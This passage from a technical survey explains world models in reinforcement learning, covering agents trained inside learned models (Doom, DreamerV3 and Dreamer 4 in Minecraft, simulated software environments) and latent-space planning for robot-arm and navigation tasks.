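3. Train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies.
4. Search for a policy that survives as long as possible inside this model. The policy has only 1,088 weights, and the search is an evolutionary method similar to CEM.
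5. Test the policy in the real game.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick exists in Doom. Unlike a player of the real game, who sees only the screen, the policy also received the recurrent network's memory as an input, so it could look for actions that pushed this memory into states where no fireballs followed.

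Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model more random. At each step, the recurrent network predicts the probabilities of several possible outcomes, and a *temperature* τ controls how often the model picks unlikely ones. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ). If a monster has a 10% chance of shooting, a temperature of 0.1 reduces that chance to about one in 3.5 billion, while 1.15 raises it to about 13%. The table gives average scores and standard deviations for policies trained at five temperatures.

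| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies almost always survived to the end in the model but did no better than random actions in the game. At 0.1, the monsters in the model never shot, so the policy had nothing to learn from. At higher temperatures, the monsters shot fireballs again. The model's flaws also became harder to exploit, because a trick that depends on an exact sequence of predictions fails when the predictions vary. At 1.30, surviving in the model became so hard that the policy learned less, though its results were more consistent.

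The two policies that scored highest in the model were the worst in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test in the real game to find the best temperature. Adding randomness to the model also can't make up for gaps in its training data. Random play provided enough data for this scenario, but it would never show what tools do in a game where the agent must first make them. For such tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent acts, retrains its model on the new experience and then improves its policy.

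### Imagination training in Dreamer

The Dreamer agents run this loop continuously. DreamerV3 represents its situation with the latent states of a recurrent state-space model, and it trains its policy on short rollouts from states it has really visited, as MBPO does:

1. Take latent states from stored experience.
2. From each one, let the policy choose an action and the model predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Repeat this for 15 steps without generating any images.
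3. Compute the return of each imagined step from the predicted rewards and a value network's estimates.
4. Train the value network to predict these returns, and make actions more likely if their return was higher than the value network expected.

The return R of a step is

R = r + γ · c · [ (1 − λ) · v + λ · R′ ]

where r is the predicted reward, c is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise, v is the estimated value of the next state, and R′ is the return from there, computed in the same way. At the end of the rollout, the value estimate takes the place of R′. With λ at 0.95, the return combines many imagined rewards with value estimates from every step, so it doesn't depend entirely on the last one.

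The agent also acts in the real environment while its policy trains, so new experience can correct the model errors that the policy exploits. The Doom agent's model never got such corrections because all its data came from before the policy existed.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on finding diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which every world is new and players gather materials to make better tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps. The agent's 15 imagined steps cover three quarters of a second. Its discount is 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value, and a reward 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. The agent could learn the task because it also received a reward of 1 for each of 11 earlier items, from the first log to the iron pickaxe.

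All ten DreamerV3 training runs in Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the three model-free agents in the comparison found any. DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Each run used one GPU for about nine days. VPT (Video PreTraining), an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from human play and then practiced in the game, used 720 GPUs for nine days.

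DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft, but not reliably. By the end of training, it succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes. The game was also simplified. The agent could craft an item with a single action, broke blocks more easily than a human player and received its inventory as a list of numbers.

### Dreamer 4's world model

Running a half-trained policy does no harm in Minecraft but could break a robot, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, asked whether an agent could learn to find diamonds in the game from recordings alone. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of video of people playing, along with their recorded keyboard and mouse actions, and never played the game during training. In the test, it saw only the screen and had to craft items through the game's menus with the mouse.

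One of the world model's two parts is a *tokenizer* with 400 million parameters, which compresses each frame from about 690,000 numbers to 8,192. It is trained to reconstruct frames with up to 90% of their image patches hidden, which makes the world model's generated videos more consistent.

Dreamer 4's *dynamics model*, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters, predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It is a kind of *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it over several passes, often 64 per frame. Dreamer 4 needs only four passes because its network also learns to take larger steps, by predicting where two half-sized steps would lead.

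Several design choices reduce compounding error in long rollouts:

- In training, each frame in a sequence gets its own random amount of noise, so the model learns to predict from imperfect earlier frames. During a rollout, the model also adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, which makes small flaws in them matter less.
- The training input is a mixture (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁ of noise z₀ and a clean frame z₁. Many diffusion models learn to predict the difference z₁ − z₀, which contains the fine-grained noise. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame z₁, and the loss compares it with the real one.
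- The loss gives more weight to less noisy inputs, because a very noisy input tells the model little about the frame.
- Some training sequences are longer than the model's memory, so the model doesn't come to expect the start of a video at the beginning of its input.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap added such changes one after another and measured the quality of 20-second generated videos with the Fréchet video distance, which is lower when the videos are more like real ones.

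| Version of the dynamics model | Frames per second | Video distance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes | 9.1 | 875 |
| 4 passes, trained to take large steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| Also predicts and compares clean frames | 9.1 | 151 |
| Also gives less noisy inputs more weight | 9.1 | 102 |
| Complete model | 21.4 | 57 |

If the complete model predicts differences instead of clean frames, its distance rises from 57 to 124. This measure compares short clips, so a video could score well even if the player's actions had the wrong effects. In a separate test, a person attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built.

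The model's context covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds at 20 frames per second. Earlier Minecraft models covered at most 1.6 seconds, but 9.6 seconds is still short for a task that takes 20 minutes. If the player turns away from a furnace for more than 9.6 seconds, the model has no record of where the furnace was. Items in the inventory also sometimes change for no reason.

Most of the model's knowledge doesn't depend on recorded actions. When it was trained on all the video but only 100 hours of actions, knowing the actions improved its accuracy by 85% to 100% as much, depending on the measure, as when it was trained with all 2,541 hours of actions. This could matter for robots, because video alone is much easier to find than video with a record of every movement.

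### Three training phases

Dreamer 4 trains in three phases:

1. **World model.** The tokenizer and then the dynamics model learn from the recordings.
2. **Imitation.** The agent gets a task, such as mining iron ore, as an additional input. A policy learns to predict what the human players did, and a reward model learns to recognize success.
3. **Imagination training.** The policy practices inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. Only the policy and a value network change in this phase.

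Two precautions in the second phase keep the world model from predicting success too often. The policy trains on sequences in which players completed a task, but the dynamics model continues to train on ordinary sequences. If it trained mostly on successes, it might predict success whatever the agent did. The part of the network that predicts the next frame also isn't given the task. Otherwise the model could learn that iron appears whenever the task is to mine iron, even if the agent does nothing to find it.

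In the third phase, the agent can't test its ideas in the game, so nothing corrects a policy that exploits the model. Dreamer 4 instead penalizes the policy for moving away from the imitation policy. The training loss is

0.5 · (average of ln π(a|s) over worse-than-expected actions) − 0.5 · (average of ln π(a|s) over better-than-expected actions) + 0.3 · KL[π ‖ π_prior]

where π is the policy and π_prior is a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The first two terms make bad actions less likely and good ones more likely. They ignore how much better or worse an action was, so one wildly overestimated return has no more influence than any other.

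The KL term penalizes the policy for choosing actions that people rarely took. If the imitation policy takes an action 30% of the time, raising this to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.09, provided all other actions keep their relative proportions. If the imitation policy takes the action only 0.1% of the time, raising this to 50% gives 2.8, about 30 times as much. The recordings contain few examples of such actions, so the model's predictions for them are probably less reliable. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect on its search. The penalty also makes it harder for the policy to learn good strategies that people seldom used.

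### Diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested each agent in 1,000 new worlds for up to 60 minutes each. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item. Gemma 3 is a vision-language model that Google pretrained on images and text. The last column gives Dreamer 4's average time to obtain each item in the episodes where it succeeded.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 | Minutes |
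|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 2.0 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 2.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 4.4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 5.0 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 6.7 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 9.9 |
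| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 | 11.0 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

These were the first diamonds that any agent obtained after learning only from recordings. They show that training inside a learned model can improve a policy beyond what imitation achieves, without any practice in the real environment. The improvement is clearest for the iron pickaxe, where the success rate rose from 16.9% to 29.0%. For the first six items, this training made the policy faster but no more reliable.

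Learning to predict video helped the agent even before it trained in imagination. An agent trained by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes when it used the world model's network, compared with 0.6% when its network was trained from scratch. This 16.3-point gain is larger than the 12 points from imagination training. Some MuZero experiments also suggested that learning a model helps partly by giving the policy a better internal representation.

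Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only 7 of 1,000 episodes. With so few successes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The last step was by far the weakest, as only about one in 40 episodes with an iron pickaxe led to a diamond. The agent had its pickaxe after 13 minutes on average and could keep looking for another 47, so lack of time doesn't explain this.

Dreamer 4 also didn't have to work out the route to a diamond. The researchers wrote a fixed list of 25 tasks, starting with ten logs and ending with the diamond, and the agent learned to carry them out one at a time. An imitation policy with the same world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes when it was told the current task, but in only 0.1% when it wasn't.

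Dreamer 4's success rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%. DreamerV3's episodes ended after 30 minutes or at the first death, while Dreamer 4 had 60 minutes and respawned after dying. But DreamerV3 had simpler actions and could read its inventory directly. Training Dreamer 4 also took far more hardware, between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, although one H100 GPU can run the finished world model in real time.

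### After Dreamer 4

Several newer agents have tried the diamond task. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) presents Mirror, which made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of 128 episodes after about 10 million steps in the game. After the same number of steps, DreamerV3 had a success rate of 1.7%, with the same time limit and easier controls. In *Embodied Graph* (2026), an agent whose world model represents relations found diamonds within 5 million steps, which neither DreamerV3 nor another world-model agent did in the paper's tests. Both new agents practice in the game, so neither replaces Dreamer 4 as a test of learning from recordings. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes an open-source reproduction of Dreamer 4, including its training code.

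AI agents can now do more in Minecraft than collect diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that language-model agents finished the game, and mentions a Claude Opus 5 agent that killed the final boss with the help of 37 high-level tools. The diamond task is still useful for testing how much a policy can learn inside a world model.

Exploitation is still a problem in such training. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy for a ten-hero battle game inside a learned model. Within a few updates, the policy's win rate in the real game fell almost to zero, while its results in the model kept improving. Lower learning rates didn't help. The solution combined the remedies of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4. The researchers kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the best one so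 far, which they replaced only when a new one won more real games. With the same policy training, retraining the model raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

Current robot world models may not be good enough for this kind of training. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes the robot world model A2World as too inaccurate to optimize a policy inside it. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*, reports that Hafner and Yan have founded a company to build world models for humanoid robots, starting from internet video.

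*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) estimates how far an agent can trust its model's predictions. In one maze test, an agent that acted on this estimate reached its goal after 190 steps, compared with 362 for plain DreamerV3.

### Adding a little planning back

An agent that has trained a policy in a world model still has the model when it acts. *Dream-MPC* uses it to improve the policy's choice just before each action:

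1. Let the policy imagine five short action sequences, and mix in some of the actions planned at the previous step.
2. Score each sequence by its predicted rewards and final value, minus a penalty for uncertainty.
3. Calculate how the score would change with each action, and shift the actions slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.

The third step is *gradient ascent*. Because the model is a neural network, the agent can calculate the effect of a small change in an action instead of trying many random changes. With a horizon of three steps, the method needs 5 × 3 = 15 model evaluations per decision instead of 9,216.

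The table shows scores on four simulated control tasks, averaged over three training runs, for an earlier Dreamer agent, CEM combined with a policy, and Dreamer with the new planner.

| Task | Dreamer | CEM with a policy | Dreamer with Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 134 | 12 | 147 |
| Cheetah | 751 | 674 | 836 |
| Hopper | 182 | 43 | 298 |
| Walker | 575 | 638 | 632 |

Planning helped on all four tasks, though the difference on Acrobot was much smaller than the variation between runs. Across 24 tasks, the method also raised the average score of BMPC, the extension of TD-MPC2, by 20.5%.

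A weak policy limits how much such a small search can achieve. On tasks from DeepMind Control, TD-MPC2's policy alone averaged 367. Dream-MPC raised this to 433, but TD-MPC2's own planner reached 657, probably because its 512 sequences include actions the policy would never produce. Planning can also make a good policy worse. On a button-pressing task, BMPC's policy succeeded in every episode without planning but in only 67% with Dream-MPC, though three training runs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

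Dream-MPC does less computation than BMPC's usual planner, but it was barely faster on a fast GPU because a GPU can evaluate hundreds of sequences at the same time. A decision took 18.2 milliseconds with Dream-MPC and 18.8 with the usual planner. The difference in computation may matter more on a robot's onboard computer.

### Simulated environments for software agents

A world model can also predict text. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a language model simulates environments that software agents work in, such as a command line, a search engine or a phone. The agent enters a command, and the model predicts the output a real computer would return. The Qwen Team trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions and then used it to train separate agents, which they tested in real environments.

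Training in 4,000 simulated office and coding environments raised an agent's score on the benchmark QwenClawBench from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general language model as the simulator, the score was 47.8, so the quality of the simulation mattered.

But accurate-looking output was not enough to improve results on Tool Decathlon, which tests agents on tasks across 32 applications. Ordinary simulated training lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%, which the Qwen Team attributes to missing information about the environment. A simulator without information about which files exist has to make them up, much as a model without a memory of the furnace has to make up its location. When the researchers gave the simulator detailed instructions, including what errors to produce and which results to hold back, the success rate rose to 36.1%.

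Search is harder to simulate because the model can't contain the whole web. On a test of its predictions, it scored 38 out of 100 for search, compared with 68 for software engineering. An agent trained on what the model invents might also learn it as fact. The Qwen Team avoided this by simulating openly fictional worlds, such as one with a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist. The agent could then learn how to search without learning false facts about the real world.

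On WideSearch, a test in which agents collect information from the real web, training with the simulated search engine raised the score from 34.0 to 50.3. Training with a live search engine for the same 60 steps reached 45.6. The simulated engine was set up to leave answers out of its results, so the agent learned to open the full pages, while the agent trained with the live engine learned to open fewer. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of harder training tasks as well as of simulation, and researchers could presumably remove answers from a real search engine's results too.

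As with Dreamer 4, learning to predict the environment was useful in itself. The Qwen Team trained an agent only to predict the results of actions, and its success rate on a command-line benchmark rose from 33.3% to 39.6% without practice at the tasks. The agent often predicted what would happen before it acted, and the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

Language models can also simulate actions before an agent chooses one, but this may add little when the agent has good instructions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reaches this conclusion for agents given tutorials. One planner it examines, WebDreamer, simulates three candidate actions three times each and samples ten ratings of every simulation, so each choice requires 90 ratings.

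## Distant goals in robot-arm tasks

Dreamer 4 could practice in imagination only after a network had learned to recognize success at each task. A robot can plan without any reward if someone gives it a picture of the finished task, such as a photo of a cup on a shelf. The usual method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into latent states.
2. A planner tries out many short action sequences in a learned model, which predicts the latent state that each one leads to.
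3. The score of a sequence is the distance between its predicted latent state and that of the goal image. CEM searches for the sequence with the smallest distance.
4. The robot carries out the first part of this sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

The same model can pursue any goal that someone can photograph. But the planner has only the distance to the goal image to judge whether a short plan helps reach that goal, whereas TD-MPC2 uses a value network for this.

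### V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder learned by predicting the latent representation of hidden parts of each video. They then froze the encoder's weights and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The predictor predicts the next latent state from the current one and a movement of the arm.

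The model was tested on arms in two labs that did not appear in the recordings. The arm reached a requested position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. The planner looked only one action ahead, at most about 13 centimeters of movement, and took 16 seconds to choose each action.

Moving an object required intermediate goals, so Assran and colleagues gave the planner three goal images in sequence: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked toward these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. Without the first two images, picking up and placing an object would require much longer plans, which Assran and colleagues leave to future work.

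*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a much smaller alternative, with 15 million parameters. It trains the encoder and the predictor together on recordings of the task environment. Besides prediction error, the loss has a term that pushes the latent states to spread out like a normal distribution, which keeps the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. The encoder reduces each image to 192 numbers, so computing a complete plan takes less than a second. Maes and colleagues also name short planning horizons as a limitation.

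### The plannable range

How far away can a goal be before the distance stops being useful? Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this for predictors built on five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1. They used Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. Their test works as follows:

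1. Choose a moment in a successful demonstration by an expert. Take the expert's next actions and 100 random action sequences of the same length.
2. Let the model imagine each sequence for K steps.
3. Take as the target the image that the expert saw L steps later. Score each sequence by how close it comes to the target at any point: min over k ≤ K of [1 − cos(ẑ_k, z_L)], where ẑ_k is the latent state predicted after k steps, z_L is the target's latent state, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them.
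4. Calculate the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's.

A useless score would give 50% on average. The *plannable range* is the largest tested L at which the average is at most 10%. The table shows this average for V-JEPA 2.1 on four tasks with doors and drawers.

| Steps imagined (K) | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
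| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With five-step rollouts, the plannable range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and five for the other three encoders. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish each of the sixteen tasks in the main evaluation. When closing a drawer with the target 20 steps ahead, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's, so the score ranked the expert's sequence lower than chance would.

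Training the predictor on its own outputs for five steps instead of one raised the range from five steps to ten, but training it for up to 20 steps brought no further gain. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but also left the range at ten steps. Longer rollouts did extend the range, as the table shows. However, random sequences are easy for the expert's actions to beat. When the alternatives were small variations of those actions, about 13% of them beat the expert's actions with V-JEPA 2.1, even when the rollout reached a target 20 steps ahead.

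Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the ranking test on 2,958 recorded episodes of a real robot arm. The range was zero to five steps, or at most one second of movement. The steps differ in length from Meta-World's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The test only ranked recorded actions and did not control a robot.

### A perfect model and a misleading distance

To test whether prediction errors caused the short range, Alrasheed and colleagues had the planner try each action sequence in the simulator itself and score it by the actual distance of the hand and object from their target positions. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps further along an expert's demonstration, and in 41% when the target was 20 steps further along.

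The learned model's success rates were 76% and 40%. Better predictions might therefore help with nearby targets, but a perfect model did hardly any better on the distant ones.

A short-sighted planner goes wrong when the way to the goal begins with a detour. To put a cup on a shelf, an arm may first have to move away from the shelf to fetch the cup. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, give a simple mathematical example. A point moves along a U-shaped track, the curve y = x². Suppose it starts on the left side at (−1, 1), and the goal is higher up on the right side at (2, 4). Each action moves the point to the right by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. The squared distance to the goal is

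(x − 2)² + (x² − 4)²

which is 9 + 9 = 18 at the start. Five full moves take the point to x = −0.375, near the bottom of the track, where the squared distance is 20.5. Smaller moves increase the distance too, so the best-scoring plan is to stay still. The planner makes the same choice each time it replans and never moves.

The planner's predictions are exact and its search finds the best-scoring plan, so neither a better model nor a more thorough search over five actions would help. If it planned 11 actions ahead, it could reach x = 0.375, where the squared distance is 17.5, and it would start moving. A nearer target would also work, because if the planner aims first for the bottom of the track and then for the goal, every move reduces the distance to its current target.

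### Longer rollouts, new observations and expert subgoals

Alrasheed and colleagues compared several remedies on all sixteen tasks, with 20 episodes per task and V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder. In all but the last row, the target is the final image from an expert's attempt at the same episode. The fourth column shows the number of model predictions used for each decision.

| Steps imagined | New observations | Target | Predictions per decision | Success |
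|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None after the first | Finished task | 1,500 | 23% |
| 30 | None after the first | Finished task | 9,000 | 36% |
| 5 | After every step | Finished task | 1,500 | 30% |
| 30 | After every step | Finished task | 1,530 | 47% |
| 30 | After every step | Finished task | 9,000 | 52% |
| 5 | After every step | Expert's state five steps ahead | 1,500 | 76% |

Replanning from new observations added seven percentage points with five-step rollouts and 16 with 30-step rollouts. An observation corrects the planner's estimate of the current state, but with five-step rollouts the planner still compares a short plan with a distant goal.

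Planning all the way to the goal helped even without extra computation. The planner that succeeded 47% of the time tried 17 candidate sequences per round instead of 100, so that it could simulate each one further ahead. Trying 100 of these longer sequences took six times as much computation and raised success to 52%.

The quality of the model matters more once rollouts are long enough. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, extending the rollout from five to 20 steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. Part of this difference may come from the scores, because only the planner with the simulator used true distances.

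Nearby *subgoals*, or intermediate targets, helped most. At each step, the planner found the point in the expert's demonstration that looked most like the current situation and aimed for the state five steps later. This gives the planner a lot of help, because an expert must already have solved the same episode with the objects in the same places. The planner still needs a good model to reach the subgoals. In a smaller comparison, a planner with the same subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes.

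### Choosing among a robot policy's proposals

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. It can propose sensible actions, but it doesn't predict their outcomes. Alrasheed and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA called π₀ on Meta-World and combined it with their world model. At each step, the VLA proposed eight action sequences. The world model predicted where each would lead, and the robot carried out the first step of the sequence predicted to come closest to an expert subgoal.

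This raised success on the sixteen tasks from 65% to 77% without lowering it on any task. On the seven tasks where the VLA had the most room for improvement, the learned model achieved 82% of the gain that the simulator achieved in the same role. An untrained predictor with the same subgoals did worse than the VLA alone, so the subgoals alone can't explain the improvement.

The world model can only be used to choose among the actions that the vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes. In the pick-and-place task, choosing this way raised successes from 4 to 12 out of 20. When the task was to pull a handle, the VLA never succeeded, and choosing with the world model didn't help. On four tasks with new objects or movements, the success rate rose only from 2.5% to 6.2%.

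### A better score in TwoRoom

A planner can use a more reliable measure of progress instead of moving the target closer. The clearest evidence for this comes from TwoRoom, a simple environment in which a point moves between two rooms connected by a door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, independently reimplemented LeWorldModel there. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away in the recorded data, but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

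In an August 2026 follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) looked for the cause. The predictions were good enough. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the error in the predicted latent state was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move.

The latent distance was much less reliable. Singh compared it with the true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions.

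| True distance (in units of the arena) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

When the agent is more than about 80 units from the goal, the latent distance hardly changes as the agent moves further away, and beyond about 120 units it falls, so a plan can improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures with distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started. The latent state still contains the agent's position. A linear formula fitted to 350 examples recovered the agent's position in other examples with an average error of 1.7 units.

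Singh then replaced the score but kept the encoder, predictor and search. One replacement is the distance between two positions calculated with the formula. The other is an estimate of how many steps apart two images are, made by a small network trained on recordings. The table shows success for goals 100 steps away, with 50 goals per test, for Singh's model and the one Maes and colleagues released.

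| Score | Singh's model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The predicted number of steps worked best in Singh's model, although it matched the straight-line distance less closely than the recovered positions did. Its advantage is that it takes the wall into account, which matters because two points on opposite sides can be close together and still take many steps to connect. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the predicted number of steps was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them than when it did not, whereas the latent distance was 4% lower.

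A learned score is less reliable during planning because its network, trained on latent states from real images, has to judge predicted ones. The released model's less accurate predictions raised the network's average error from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. Singh reduced this problem by retraining the network on predicted states as well, but the simple formula still worked much better.

More accurate one-step predictions did not guarantee better planning. Another of Singh's models had seven times the one-step prediction error, yet it reached 80% of the distant goals with the ordinary latent distance. In that model, the latent distance kept rising with the true distance.

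These results come from one very simple environment and a single training run per model, but *Slot-JEPA* (2026) points to a similar problem in a robot-arm reaching task. Common latent distances gave little guidance far from the goal. Even when computed from real observations, they tracked the hand's true distance to the goal less well than the paper's own score did, so prediction errors alone couldn't explain the failures.

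### Subgoals without an expert

A planner can also find nearby subgoals without a demonstration of the same episode. Liu and colleagues take them from the recordings used to train the world model. Their planner searches for a recorded segment whose first image resembles the current one and whose last resembles the goal, then uses the image five steps after the segment's start as the subgoal. In tests with LeWorldModel on four tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away, this raised average success from 9.2% to 59.8% without further training.

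On every task, two rounds of CEM search towards a nearby subgoal beat 30 rounds towards the final goal. LeWorldModel's usual planner, which looks 25 steps ahead instead of five, reached 26.6%. However, the new method requires the number of steps to the goal and depends on recordings that resemble the route.

Dividing the path between the start and the goal into equal parts doesn't work well. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) tried subgoals on a straight line between the latent states of the start and the goal. Planning with these subgoals worked poorly, even though a network could infer the actions between neighboring recorded states almost perfectly. A point halfway between two latent states may not correspond to any situation the robot can reach.

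Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, instead train a model to generate reachable subgoals. Their method, ID-WM, is a form of *hierarchical planning*, in which one planner chooses subgoals and another finds the actions to reach them. The subgoals come from a diffusion model that always turns the same starting state and noise into the same result. Choosing the noise therefore amounts to choosing where to go, without deciding how to get there. ID-WM plans as follows:

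1. From the current state and a vector of random noise, the diffusion model generates a state that the agent could reach in about 25 steps. From that state and more noise, it generates the next subgoal, until there are five.
2. CEM searches for the noise vectors that bring the last subgoal as close as possible to the goal.
3. For each subgoal in turn, CEM searches for suitable actions in an ordinary world model, and the agent carries them out.
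4. After the last subgoal, the agent makes a new plan if it hasn't reached the goal.

This search can exploit the diffusion model, because extreme noise can produce unreachable subgoals. Penalizing noise values above 2 or below −2 made planning more successful.

Most of the tests used Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The table compares ID-WM with a planner without subgoals and with HWM, the method from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). HWM also plans on two levels, but its upper level searches over compressed action sequences instead of noise.

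| Push-T test | No subgoals | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions as input, fixed goal | 19% | 38% | 100% |
| Positions as input, random goals | 21% | 20% | 77% |
| The same, with shifted and rotated training data added | 10% | 16% | 100% |
| Images as input, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| Images as input, goal 50 steps away | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| Images as input, goal 75 steps away | 0% | 14% | 50% |
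| Images as input, random goals | 0% | 2% | 26% |

ID-WM's advantage is largest for distant goals. In a medium-sized maze, the planner without subgoals already reached 97% of goals, so ID-WM added only two percentage points. Results are much weaker with images than with exact positions, and a robot with a camera would usually have to work from images.

Generating subgoals also takes time. With positions as input, ID-WM needed 53 seconds of computation to reach a goal, compared with 17 for the planner without subgoals. When Zhou and colleagues let the simpler planner replan three times as often to offset this difference, its success rate on random goals rose only from 21% to 28%.

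The spacing of the subgoals matters too. With the same total lookahead, 25 closely spaced subgoals gave a success rate of 6%, while five widely spaced ones gave 96%. ID-WM still scores its last subgoal by distance to the goal, so a detour longer than its total lookahead of about 125 steps could presumably mislead it. It also doesn't optimize for the shortest route. In the medium maze, its successful runs averaged 164 steps, compared with 34 for a method with a learned value function.

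Adding planning levels doesn't always stop success from falling as goals get farther away. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) reports that HWM's success in TwoRoom fell from 100% for goals 25 steps away to 48% for goals 100 steps away. The paper's own method, which uses two latent spaces, still reached 92.5% at 100 steps. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of planning, each with its own latent space. In a simulated maze, this raised success from 18% to 73% with less computation than a single level.

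Hierarchical planning has also worked on a real robot arm. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that HWM succeeded in about 70% of pick-and-place attempts when given only an image of the finished task, while a single-level planner never succeeded. ID-WM was tested only in simulation, and H-JEPA's test on real-robot videos compared its plans with the recordings and did not control a robot. *FF-JEPA* (2026) points out that images of the finished task are often unavailable, and instead trains a network to predict subgoals for a given task.

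## Search errors and scoring errors in a block-pushing task

A planner can also fail when its plans could easily reach the goal. PushT, the T-shaped block task from the ID-WM tests, is convenient for finding out why. The agent steers a round pusher on a flat surface, seen from above. The pusher can't pull, so it has to go around the block to push it back or turn it the other way.

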